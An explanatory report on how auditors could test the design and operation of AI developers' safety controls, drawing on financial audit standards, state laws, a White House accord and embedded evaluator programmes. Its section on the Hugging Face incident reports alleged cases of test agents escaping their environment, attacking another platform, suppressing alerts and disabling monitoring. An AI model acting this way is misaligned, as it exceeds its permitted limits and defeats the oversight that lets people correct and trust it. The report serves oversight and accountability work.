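# Testing the design and operating effectiveness of controls over AI safety processes

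## Tests of controls and the safety processes they would examine

An audit of AI safety controls independently examines whether an AI developer carries out the safety steps it has promised. The companies that train the most capable models, usually called frontier developers, publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which model capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do before building or releasing a model that has them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Many of the promises in these frameworks are procedures, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, having somebody senior read the results before approving a release, and giving employees somewhere to report problems.

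Outsiders can see a developer's safety policy and later the model it releases, but very little of what happens in between. If a developer announces that its safety committee reviewed a new model before launch, outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the committee spent an afternoon on the full test results or its chair typed "approved" into a chat window the morning after the first customers logged in.

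Shareholders in ordinary companies have a similar problem when a company tells them that managers check payments before money leaves the bank, because they cannot watch it happen. Auditors deal with this through tests of controls. For companies listed in the United States, the rules are in *AS 2201*, which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the body that oversees those companies' auditors, adopted in 2007. The standard covers financial reporting, but its definitions carry over to AI safety fairly well if a release that breaks the safety framework is substituted for a serious error in the accounts.

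### Design and operation

A control is a specific, repeatable action by a person or system that prevents or detects a failure to meet a stated objective. If a company wants to pay suppliers only for goods that have arrived, one control would be for a finance manager to compare the supplier's invoice with the purchase order and delivery note before any payment above $10,000, and to initial the invoice if all the figures agree. A general instruction to be careful with payments is not a control, because nobody could establish afterwards whether it was followed on a particular occasion.

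The auditor first considers design effectiveness, which is whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the right authority performed it as described. The invoice check has a design weakness because a clerk can split an $18,000 order into two $9,000 invoices and get both past the manager, however diligent the manager is.

A control operates effectively if someone with the necessary authority and competence performs it as designed throughout the audit period. A manager might initial invoices without opening them, or an assistant might initial them while the manager is on holiday. Either would be an operating failure, even if the control were well designed.

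The same distinction applies to a model release. A software gate might block any model without an approval on file. If the gate checks only the model's name, its design is flawed, because a team can obtain approval, retrain the model and release the new version on the old approval. If the gate checks the exact version but an engineer switched it off for two weeks in March, the design is sound but the control failed in operation.

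The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation, meaning a case where it should have operated as designed but did not. It also notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works. One late approval, for example, can cast doubt on a whole process.

A safety audit has to cover the whole period, including any months before a weak control was replaced. Under the financial standard, the auditor's opinion on controls relates to a single date, normally the end of the company's year. If management replaced a weak control early enough for the new one to build up a track record, the auditor need not test the old one for that opinion. A company can correct its accounts before it publishes them, but if a model reached users in March without a review, repairing the release gate in October does not change the fact that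 people had been using it since March.

### The four procedures

The PCAOB ranks the auditor's procedures by the evidence they ordinarily give, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and reperformance.

With the invoice check, inquiry means asking the manager what she does. She may describe it accurately, or she may describe what the manual tells her to do. Under the standard, inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence that a control is effective. Observation means watching her work through a batch, which shows that she can do the check and did it that afternoon with an auditor present. Inspection means taking, say, 25 paid invoices from across the year and looking for her initials and a date earlier than the payment. Reperformance means comparing the same 25 invoices with their orders and delivery notes again. Suppose that on one of them the supplier billed for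 400 units and the warehouse received 340. If the invoice has her initials and the right date, it passes inspection, and only reperformance shows that she did not really check it.

An auditor needs more evidence for riskier controls, such as those whose failure would cause serious harm or those that rest on complex judgement. Some controls leave no documents (the PCAOB's example is management's philosophy and operating style), and the auditor has to test those by combining weaker procedures such as inquiry and observation. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one item through the whole process, usually combining inquiry, observation, inspection and reperformance. A walkthrough is ordinarily enough to judge a control's design.

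### The path to release

Developers differ in how they turn a trained model into a product, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a state law of July 2026, gives a usable outline. Under the act, a framework must cover capability thresholds, mitigations, review before deployment, internal governance, and incident response. The steps run roughly as follows, in the order they would happen and with the software a large company would normally use to support them.

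1. Evaluation. Staff, sometimes with outside specialists, test whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers extra safeguards under the framework. This leaves test scripts, raw outputs and an identifier for the version tested.
2. Report. The evaluators write up the results and the state of the safeguards for the people who will decide. A shorter public version often appears as a "system card" or "model card".
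3. Safety sign-off. A named person or committee records an approval that the model may be released. The evidence is a signature, a ticket or a set of minutes, with a time.
4. Automated gate. Software checks the model registry, the database of versions and approvals, and refuses to move the model forward if a required entry is missing. The gate's log shows what it checked and when.
5. Access. People or systems beyond the training team use the model for the first time. Server logs record the moment.
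6. Monitoring. The developer watches for misuse and for unexpected behaviour by the model, and keeps the alerts.
7. Escalation. Someone with a warning takes it to a person who can restrict or withdraw the model. In a quiet year this step may leave no record.

In step 5, "release" means any event that first gives people or systems beyond the training team access to a version, including the developer's own staff and automated agents. Internal access counts because an employee can do a lot of damage with an unreviewed model, and so can the model itself if it acts as an agent on the company's systems. Illinois law uses "deploy" more narrowly, for making a model available to third parties, but it also requires the framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally".

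Much of the auditor's work is checking that the steps in a process are consistent and happened in the right order, such as whether the report and the sign-off refer to the same version and whether approval came before access. For example, a hypothetical developer requires a sign-off before each release, and its log lists 52 releases in a 12-month audit period. Four of the sign-offs are timestamped after the first access. If asked, the committee's chair might well say in good faith that approval always comes first, but comparing the timestamps would reveal four exceptions that need an explanation.

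| Procedure | Applied to the sign-off | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the chair how the committee reviews a model | She describes the policy, and practice differs |
| Observation | Attend a committee meeting | Members prepare more thoroughly with an auditor in the room |
| Inspection | Read the approval, check the version, compare its time with the server log | The committee approved a report that contained errors |
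| Reperformance | Rerun some of the evaluations, or recalculate the results from the raw outputs | The evaluation was a poor test of the danger |

The test in the last row is much harder to perform than its financial equivalent. Comparing an invoice with a delivery note takes minutes and needs no special access. Rerunning an evaluation requires access to the model, computing time and people who know the test. The last entry in the right-hand column is also beyond any test of controls, because such a test can show that a process ran but not whether the process makes the model safe.

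### Who is asking for these tests

The most prominent request came from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of its operative wording. Each company commits to four layers: internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board to receive the reports. The external party is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super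 Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord's language on models that break into other systems follows disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

"Operating as intended" is very close to the PCAOB's test of whether a control "is operating as designed". Read literally, though, the third layer covers only operation. The gate that accepts any approval under the right name works as its builders intended, and an external auditor could truthfully say so. The first layer calls for "robust" controls, but the accord does not ask the external auditor to judge whether they are robust. An auditor also needs a written design to compare practice against. If a company has never written its controls down, the auditor has only the company's current account of its intentions.

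The second layer raises the question of how much an external auditor can rely on the internal team's work. For financial audits, the PCAOB makes this depend on the team's competence and objectivity, and it rules out relying on people with low objectivity however competent they are. A safety team whose head reports to the executive in charge of product launches would have trouble meeting the objectivity requirement.

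The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but a commentary in the National Law Review points out that it creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The commentary also lists what the text leaves open: who qualifies as an independent auditor, what independence means when the company selects and pays the auditor, which test methods to use, what the auditor must report and to whom, whether anyone publishes the result, and what the board committee must do when the auditor finds something serious. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, describes the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation that still leaves questions unanswered. The omissions are forgivable in so short a document, but they mean that two signatories could both meet their commitments with audits that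 have almost nothing in common.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement" and publish a frontier AI framework, according to the bill digest in CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company implements its own processes, and how it manages risks from internal use. The requirement to implement the framework matters to an auditor because it makes the framework a claim about conduct that somebody could check, rather than a description of intentions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their practices while empowering government bodies to verify the claims.

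New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, and reports disagree on whether it includes an audit. Capitol News Illinois (2026) described a requirement for one independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found "no analog in California or New York law" for the Illinois audit. Both could be right if Latham means only that no other state requires an annual audit. None of the section headings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) mentions audits, which supports Latham's account, though a general heading such as "duties and obligations" could cover an audit requirement.

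Illinois is clear on the point. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, date the governor's signature to 6 July 2026. The law applies its audit duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, such a developer must retain a third party every year to audit its compliance with the framework and transparency requirements. The enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly settles several matters that the accord leaves open:

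- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.
- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary, unredacted. The developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking and copying.
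- The report must cover material deviations and the reasons for them, describe the audit's methodology, and include "a detailed assessment" of internal controls, with the lead auditor's signature.

The Act is weakest on audit method. It calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming a standard, and it does not mention design or operating effectiveness. An auditor could meet the requirement for a detailed assessment by describing the controls carefully and running only a few tests of them. The limits on copying could also weaken audits, since an auditor who cannot keep the evidence will find it harder to defend the conclusion a year later.

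Large developers have their own reason to want the tests done properly, because the Act prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Latham & Watkins give the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A chief executive would be wise to have someone compare the review and release timestamps before signing a statement that every release had a safety review.

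For an outsider, the accord and the Illinois law differ most in what must be published. A signatory of the accord may keep its auditor's findings private, including any opinion on how its safety controls operated. In Illinois the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. When it deploys a new model, it must also summarise how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing that model. This deployment summary is the developer's own account of outside testing, though it is easy to mistake for an audit result. It contains no independent finding on whether the sign-off came before the release.

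## What an audit of process can and cannot show about safety

The auditor first chooses what the final opinion will be about. Suppose an auditor examines the example developer, an invented company that logged 52 releases in a year, and finds that the safety committee signed off 48 of them before first access. This finding gives process assurance, because it shows that those reviews happened, and in the right order. Auditors use "assurance" to mean the confidence that an independent examiner gives to people who cannot check for themselves. A customer who wants to know whether the 48 models were safe to use needs outcome assurance, a conclusion that a model and its safeguards keep the risk acceptably low.

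The auditor also needs a standard to judge against. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, in which an outsider assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, in which the outsider judges whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. Either standard can be applied to either subject.

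| | Judged by the developer's own framework | Judged by the danger itself |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Did the committee approve each model before first access, as the framework requires? | Would this committee, with these papers and this much time, notice a dangerous model? |
| Outcome | Did the model score below the framework's capability threshold? | Is the model, with its safeguards, safe enough to release? |

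Tests of operating effectiveness belong in the top left cell. Tests of design effectiveness extend slightly into the cell to its right, but the control's objective usually comes from the framework. For example, if a developer sets its threshold so high that a model below it could help somebody build a weapon, a gate that reliably stops every model above the threshold would pass a test of design effectiveness and still allow the dangerous model to be released.

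### How sure the auditor is

Under ISAE 3000, the main international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts, an auditor can give two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and then gives a positive opinion, such as "the controls operated effectively throughout the year". Limited assurance takes less work, and the auditor reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the controls had failed.

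In a limited engagement at the example developer, the auditor might interview the committee's chair, read the policy and look at a few approvals, and could easily miss all four late sign-offs. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also check a proper sample of approvals against the server logs. Newspapers would probably report in either case that the auditor had cleared the developer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole, including its internal deployments and how it makes safety decisions. At AAL-4,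 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Financial auditors claim less, because reasonable assurance leaves some risk that managers have colluded to forge the records.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, so an audit bought in 2026 cannot provide the strongest assurance.

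### The argument over process testing

Process tests are repeatable. Two auditors with the same approvals and server logs should count the same late sign-offs, whereas two teams testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack may get different answers because one is better at prompting it. An auditor can do most of the work without access to the model, which matters to developers worried about theft. The tests also catch skipped steps, which are likely when nobody wants to delay a launch.

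Findings about process may also stay valid longer than findings about a model. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose assessing things that change slowly, such as governance, periodically, and reassessing things that change faster after events such as a new release.

An audit may also change behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. They also list employee self-censorship as a difficulty, so the effect could be positive or negative.

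The main objection is that a perfect process can approve a dangerous model. Suppose the evaluators at the example developer test a model properly by the standards of their field but never find the prompts that bring out a dangerous ability. They write an accurate report, every committee member reads it, and the chair signs two days before the first access, so every control has operated even though the model is dangerous. A team might also release a harmless model without a sign-off, which is a deviation that hurts nobody. A low deviation rate is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

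Audits can also make things worse if outsiders read too much into them. Homewood and colleagues mention a false sense of security, and the "minimalist" option they describe shows how it might arise. The reviewer would consider only structural information, such as organisation charts and published documents, and the company would announce that a review had taken place without changing any of its plans. Outsiders would learn almost nothing about whether anyone reads the evaluation results.

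Critics of process testing do not yet have a complete alternative. Failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that a model lacks it, and the strength of the evidence depends on how hard the testers looked. Rerunning evaluations can catch errors in the original work, but it cannot make a narrow test broader. For now, the practical course is to test process thoroughly and state plainly that the opinion is about process.

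### Evidence from factories and company accounts

Other industries have had audited management systems for decades, and economists have measured whether certified firms do better. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters of ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, with matched non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but total injury costs did not. The standard is meant to make products consistent, so a small effect on safety is unsurprising.

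*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) matched certification records for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard, with US government injury data. Workplaces that sought certification were safer to begin with, and certification then cut their injuries and illnesses by about 20 per cent. A certificate of this kind therefore gives outsiders some evidence of safety, partly because safer workplaces are more likely to seek one.

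Companies chose whether to seek certification, so hidden differences between them could still explain some of the gap. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided this problem by studying workplaces that California's safety regulator had picked for inspection at random. Their injury rates fell 9.4 per cent and their injury costs 26 per cent compared with matched workplaces that were eligible but not picked. This is the best evidence of the three that checking works. But the inspectors looked for physical hazards and could issue fines, so their visits were closer to outcome testing with penalties than to an audit of paperwork.

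All three studies count fairly common injuries, whereas the accidents that worry AI safety researchers are rare and large. Injury rates can improve while the risk of a large accident stays high. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign that its refining processes were safe.

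An audit can also miss defects in the process itself, as has happened in accounting. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied American companies that had corrected their published accounts and whose errors could be traced to weak controls. Only about a third had disclosed a material weakness, the most severe grade of control failure, in their reports on controls for the affected years, and that share had declined over time.

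The sample leaves out companies that never had to correct anything, so it cannot show how often a clean report is right, but it does show that a clean report is poor protection in the cases that matter most. Incentives may be part of the reason. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice, Weber and Wu found that lawsuits and changes of management were more likely after a correction if the company had reported its weak controls beforehand. An AI developer whose auditor publishes an unflattering report could reasonably fear the same consequences.

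### The Hugging Face incident and California's suit

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, while OpenAI was testing them in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and it accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. The two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has ruled on either, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

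The table below compares the state's allegations, which are untested, with OpenAI's replies. The left-hand column gives the state's paraphrase of OpenAI's assurances, from the introduction to the complaint. The replies come from OpenAI's spokesperson, as reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and from an earlier company statement in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

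| What OpenAI had said, according to the state | What the state alleges | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face | It has since made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand such behaviour, including technical and independent reports |
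| It tested models in secure environments that would hold them | It knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment | It is strengthening its safeguards, with more isolated test environments |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It broke its own internal policies | No specific answer in the reported statements |

OpenAI also says that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The state says it has received little beyond public information and redacted copies of messages.

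An auditor would treat the three rows differently. Whether OpenAI broke its own policies is a compliance question, and an auditor with the policies and the monitoring records for June and July could probably answer it. Nobody can test "constant oversight" without first defining who was watching, what they could see, and how soon they had to act. The claim about a flawed environment is about adequacy, so a compliance review would have given a clean result if OpenAI's policy prescribed that environment and staff used it as prescribed. An audit confined to approvals for customer releases would have missed the episode because it happened during testing.

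The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An auditor could use a list of these cases to check whether OpenAI's own monitoring or an outsider raised the alarm each time, and how long it took somebody to step in. That would test the monitoring against real events as well as its written description. According to the Associated Press, the state also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had managed to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Relying on alerts alone would therefore be risky, since a log with few alerts might mean either that there were few incidents or that alerts were suppressed.

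### What the embedded evaluators are to examine

Since October 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They are to assess models, safety practices and risk management, which could include testing controls. They can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions.

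Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. The German technology site appdated reports that SecureBio, which is assessing the biological and chemical part of a safety report, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Faculty, a consultancy working with Accenture, can publish without permission, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors and summarises their subject as model alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring systems.

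- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says it will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, whether in training, in evaluations or in internal deployment, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
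- METR will make separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises the company's post.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

Most of this work assesses outcomes or adequacy. Transluce, for instance, will judge whether the evaluations are good, which a test of the sign-off would not show. METR's monitoring assessment and Apollo's work on detection come closest to testing a control. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitment under the White House accord to independent assessment of its safety controls, but its summary list does not include release approvals.

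Access may limit the work further. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. The restriction on conversations is serious for a test of controls because an employee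 who knows that a review was skipped may not be on the approved list.

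## Which safety commitments can be turned into testable controls

The promises in safety frameworks vary in how easily they can be tested. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also commits the company to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. An auditor can check the reports' publication dates, but the policy gives no measure of significant effort. Before testing anything, the auditor therefore has to sort the promises into those that already work as controls, those that need a definition first, and those that would be untestable even with one.

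### From a promise to a control

Converting a commitment into a testable control takes seven steps. The example below uses Anthropic's promise about who approves its Risk Reports, with details as an auditor might write them. Anthropic's internal procedure may differ.

1. Commitment. The auditor copies out the promise, with the version and date of the framework. Anthropic will send each Risk Report, with the internal feedback and any external feedback available, to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of implementing the policy) for final review and approval.
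2. Objective. This is the result the promise is meant to secure. Here, no Risk Report should appear until two accountable people have accepted its reasoning and seen the criticisms of it.
3. Control. Both officers read the final text and the feedback, and each records an approval or a refusal.
4. Owner. The policy names two posts, so a deputy's approval is a problem unless the company has a written rule for absences.
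5. Timing. Both approvals come after the last change of substance and before publication.
6. Evidence. The auditor needs the two dated approvals, the exact text they refer to, the feedback and the time of publication.
7. Deviation. Publishing before both officers approve is a deviation, and so is rewriting a conclusion after they approve or leaving the feedback out of their papers. Correcting a typing error afterwards is not.

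The auditor and the company should agree on the seventh step, defining what counts as a failure, before anyone looks at the records. Once a late approval has turned up, the company has a strong interest in a definition that excludes it. Anthropic publishes only two to four of these reports a year, so an auditor could check them all.

It is easy to lose the objective on the way to the control. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example in which the objective is to keep a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a model is safe enough, accurate after the model's deployment. They list five controls:

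- two designated safety-case monitors
- an escalation protocol for the engineer on call
- a system for sorting user feedback
- a quarterly review of the threats
- a meeting after each release

The reviewer marks each control as implemented or not. A company could have all five marked as implemented while its safety case went out of date, because none of them requires anyone to correct it. The yes-or-no marking suits the appointment of monitors but not the quarterly review, which should happen four times a year. These faults matter little in an example that only illustrates a format, but real control lists can easily have them too. Published catalogues of control objectives help with the wording, but they don't cover the purpose of a developer's own commitment.

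### Three ways to assess a framework

Homewood and colleagues describe three methods, one of which is to turn commitments into controls. The cheapest is to grade the framework as written, marking each commitment as met, partly met or not met. Outsiders can easily follow the result because it uses the framework's own wording. But two reviewers could interpret the same commitment differently and each defend their grade, and the company learns little about what to fix.

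A control framework costs more, particularly if the company pays a professional firm to build it, and the company may have to revise it before each review. Rigid controls can also slow the response to a new danger. But staff know what they have to do, and the reviewer can test a random selection of controls under each objective and report the deviations. Because the company or a firm it hires designs the controls before the review, the company could set itself an easy test. The reviewer therefore has to judge the design of each control before testing its operation.

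The remaining method is a maturity scale, which grades processes from "reactive" to "optimized". Homewood and colleagues apply one to a promise to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At the bottom level, a company does little or no forecasting. At the third, it has a fully described process, runs it consistently and uses the forecasts in its decisions. At the top, its forecasts are as good as those of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can recalculate the scores. Companies often aim for the third level. Such a scale is expensive to build and can be a burden to keep up with. It can also encourage gradual improvement when a single repair is needed.

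Homewood and colleagues use grading as written in their minimalist package and a light or comprehensive control framework in the other two. None of the three uses a maturity scale. That seems right for tests of operating effectiveness, because a maturity grade describes how a process generally runs. The example developer could reach the third level for its release process and still have released four models before sign-off. A maturity scale is more useful for work such as forecasting, where quality matters more than whether a step happened on a given day.

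### Sorting twelve commitments

An auditor has to establish which documents apply, and OpenAI has two. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds and corresponding safeguards. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, is the company's official framework under California's SB 53. OpenAI still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was rewriting it, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's thresholds to a new model.

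The table sorts twelve commitments. The Google DeepMind entry is a phrase that Homewood and colleagues quote from the company's 2025 framework, and the company may have changed it since.

| Result | Commitment | Developer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testable now | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic | Publication dates show the gaps |
| Testable now | Have the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report | Anthropic | The policy names the approvers |
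| Testable now | Update the board quarterly on reports of possible breaches of the policy | Anthropic | Board papers should contain four updates a year |
| Testable now | Share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees | Anthropic | The auditor can count the recipients |
| Testable now | Document why a model's risks are acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding | OpenAI | Each model either has the document or does not |
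| Testable once defined | Publish an analysis on releasing a model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | Anthropic | "Significantly" needs a measure and a margin |
| Testable once defined | Publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Anthropic | The company has no deadline for making the determination |
| Testable once defined | Commission an outside review of procedural compliance approximately once a year | Anthropic | "Approximately" needs a latest date |
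| Testable once defined | Have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model rated High for cybersecurity | OpenAI | "Large-scale" has no number, and OpenAI and its critics dispute the trigger |
| Not testable | Withhold a model if its remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | OpenAI | "Acceptable" is a judgement without a stated limit |
| Not testable | Expect security measures to "evolve substantially" | Google DeepMind | Nobody can perform or skip a forecast |
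| Not testable | Make Risk Reports "direct, candid, and informative" | Anthropic | Candour depends on what the writers knew and believed |

Even the testable commitments need some care. If a quarter passes without any reports of possible breaches, an auditor has to know whether the board should still have received an update saying so. The auditor can check that OpenAI's document on acceptable risk exists, was finished before deployment and lists the conditions under which the reasoning might fail, but a full set of documents could still contain poor reasoning.

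A less obvious weakness of the 30-day promise is that Anthropic itself decides when the 30 days begin. Suppose staff begin using a powerful model in January and debate its risks until 20 April, when the company determines that they are significantly greater than before. An analysis published on 15 May would be on time, even though staff had been using the model since January. Anthropic could fix this by counting from the first internal access, or by requiring a recorded determination, positive or negative, within a fixed number of days.

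Definitions can take several attempts. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described a threshold for automated research in which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy updates that it chose the first meaning in version 3.1. It revised the threshold again in version 3.4, where it acknowledged that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

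The developer should write these definitions before the audit period starts. If auditors wrote them, they would be testing the developer against the auditors' own rules. If the developer declines, the auditor can report that the commitment is untestable as it stands. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to list such commitments.

A commitment that cannot be tested may still involve steps that can. An auditor cannot tell whether a risk was acceptable, but can find out who accepted it, when, and which documents they had. For the Google DeepMind phrase, Homewood and colleagues propose that the company name the sources it will monitor for new security practices, a method for choosing among those practices, and the people who will implement them. The forecast would remain untestable, but the company's process for keeping up to date could become a control.

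Optional wording is another obstacle. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes requiring a safety review before a model advances from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment, which is already close to a control. But it adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the Preparedness Framework. If the group saw none of them all year, the auditor would have no deviation to report. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with if-then commitments, which state when a step is compulsory.

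Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found optional wording in most of the 12 frameworks they scored, even for actions as serious as pausing development. The median score on 65 weighted criteria was 18 per cent, and the highest was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The governance results were more encouraging. The median was 20 per cent, but a company that copied each peer's best practice would have scored 75 per cent.

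Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies accountable. That seems right for limits on risk, but it may be too pessimistic about procedures, at least at Anthropic, which has rewritten its policy since they scored it. The table includes several Anthropic promises that an auditor could test now. It leaves out pledges to halt development and promises that depend on competitors' conduct, which raise separate problems.

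### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute in February 2026 shows the problems an undefined trigger can cause. OpenAI had just released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own rules. The group argued that a High rating required special safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

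OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

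The rule is in a table with separate columns for capability, risk and safeguards. The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI relied on the words "in conjunction with", which appear in the risk column, in a sentence about models that could bypass the company's safeguards.

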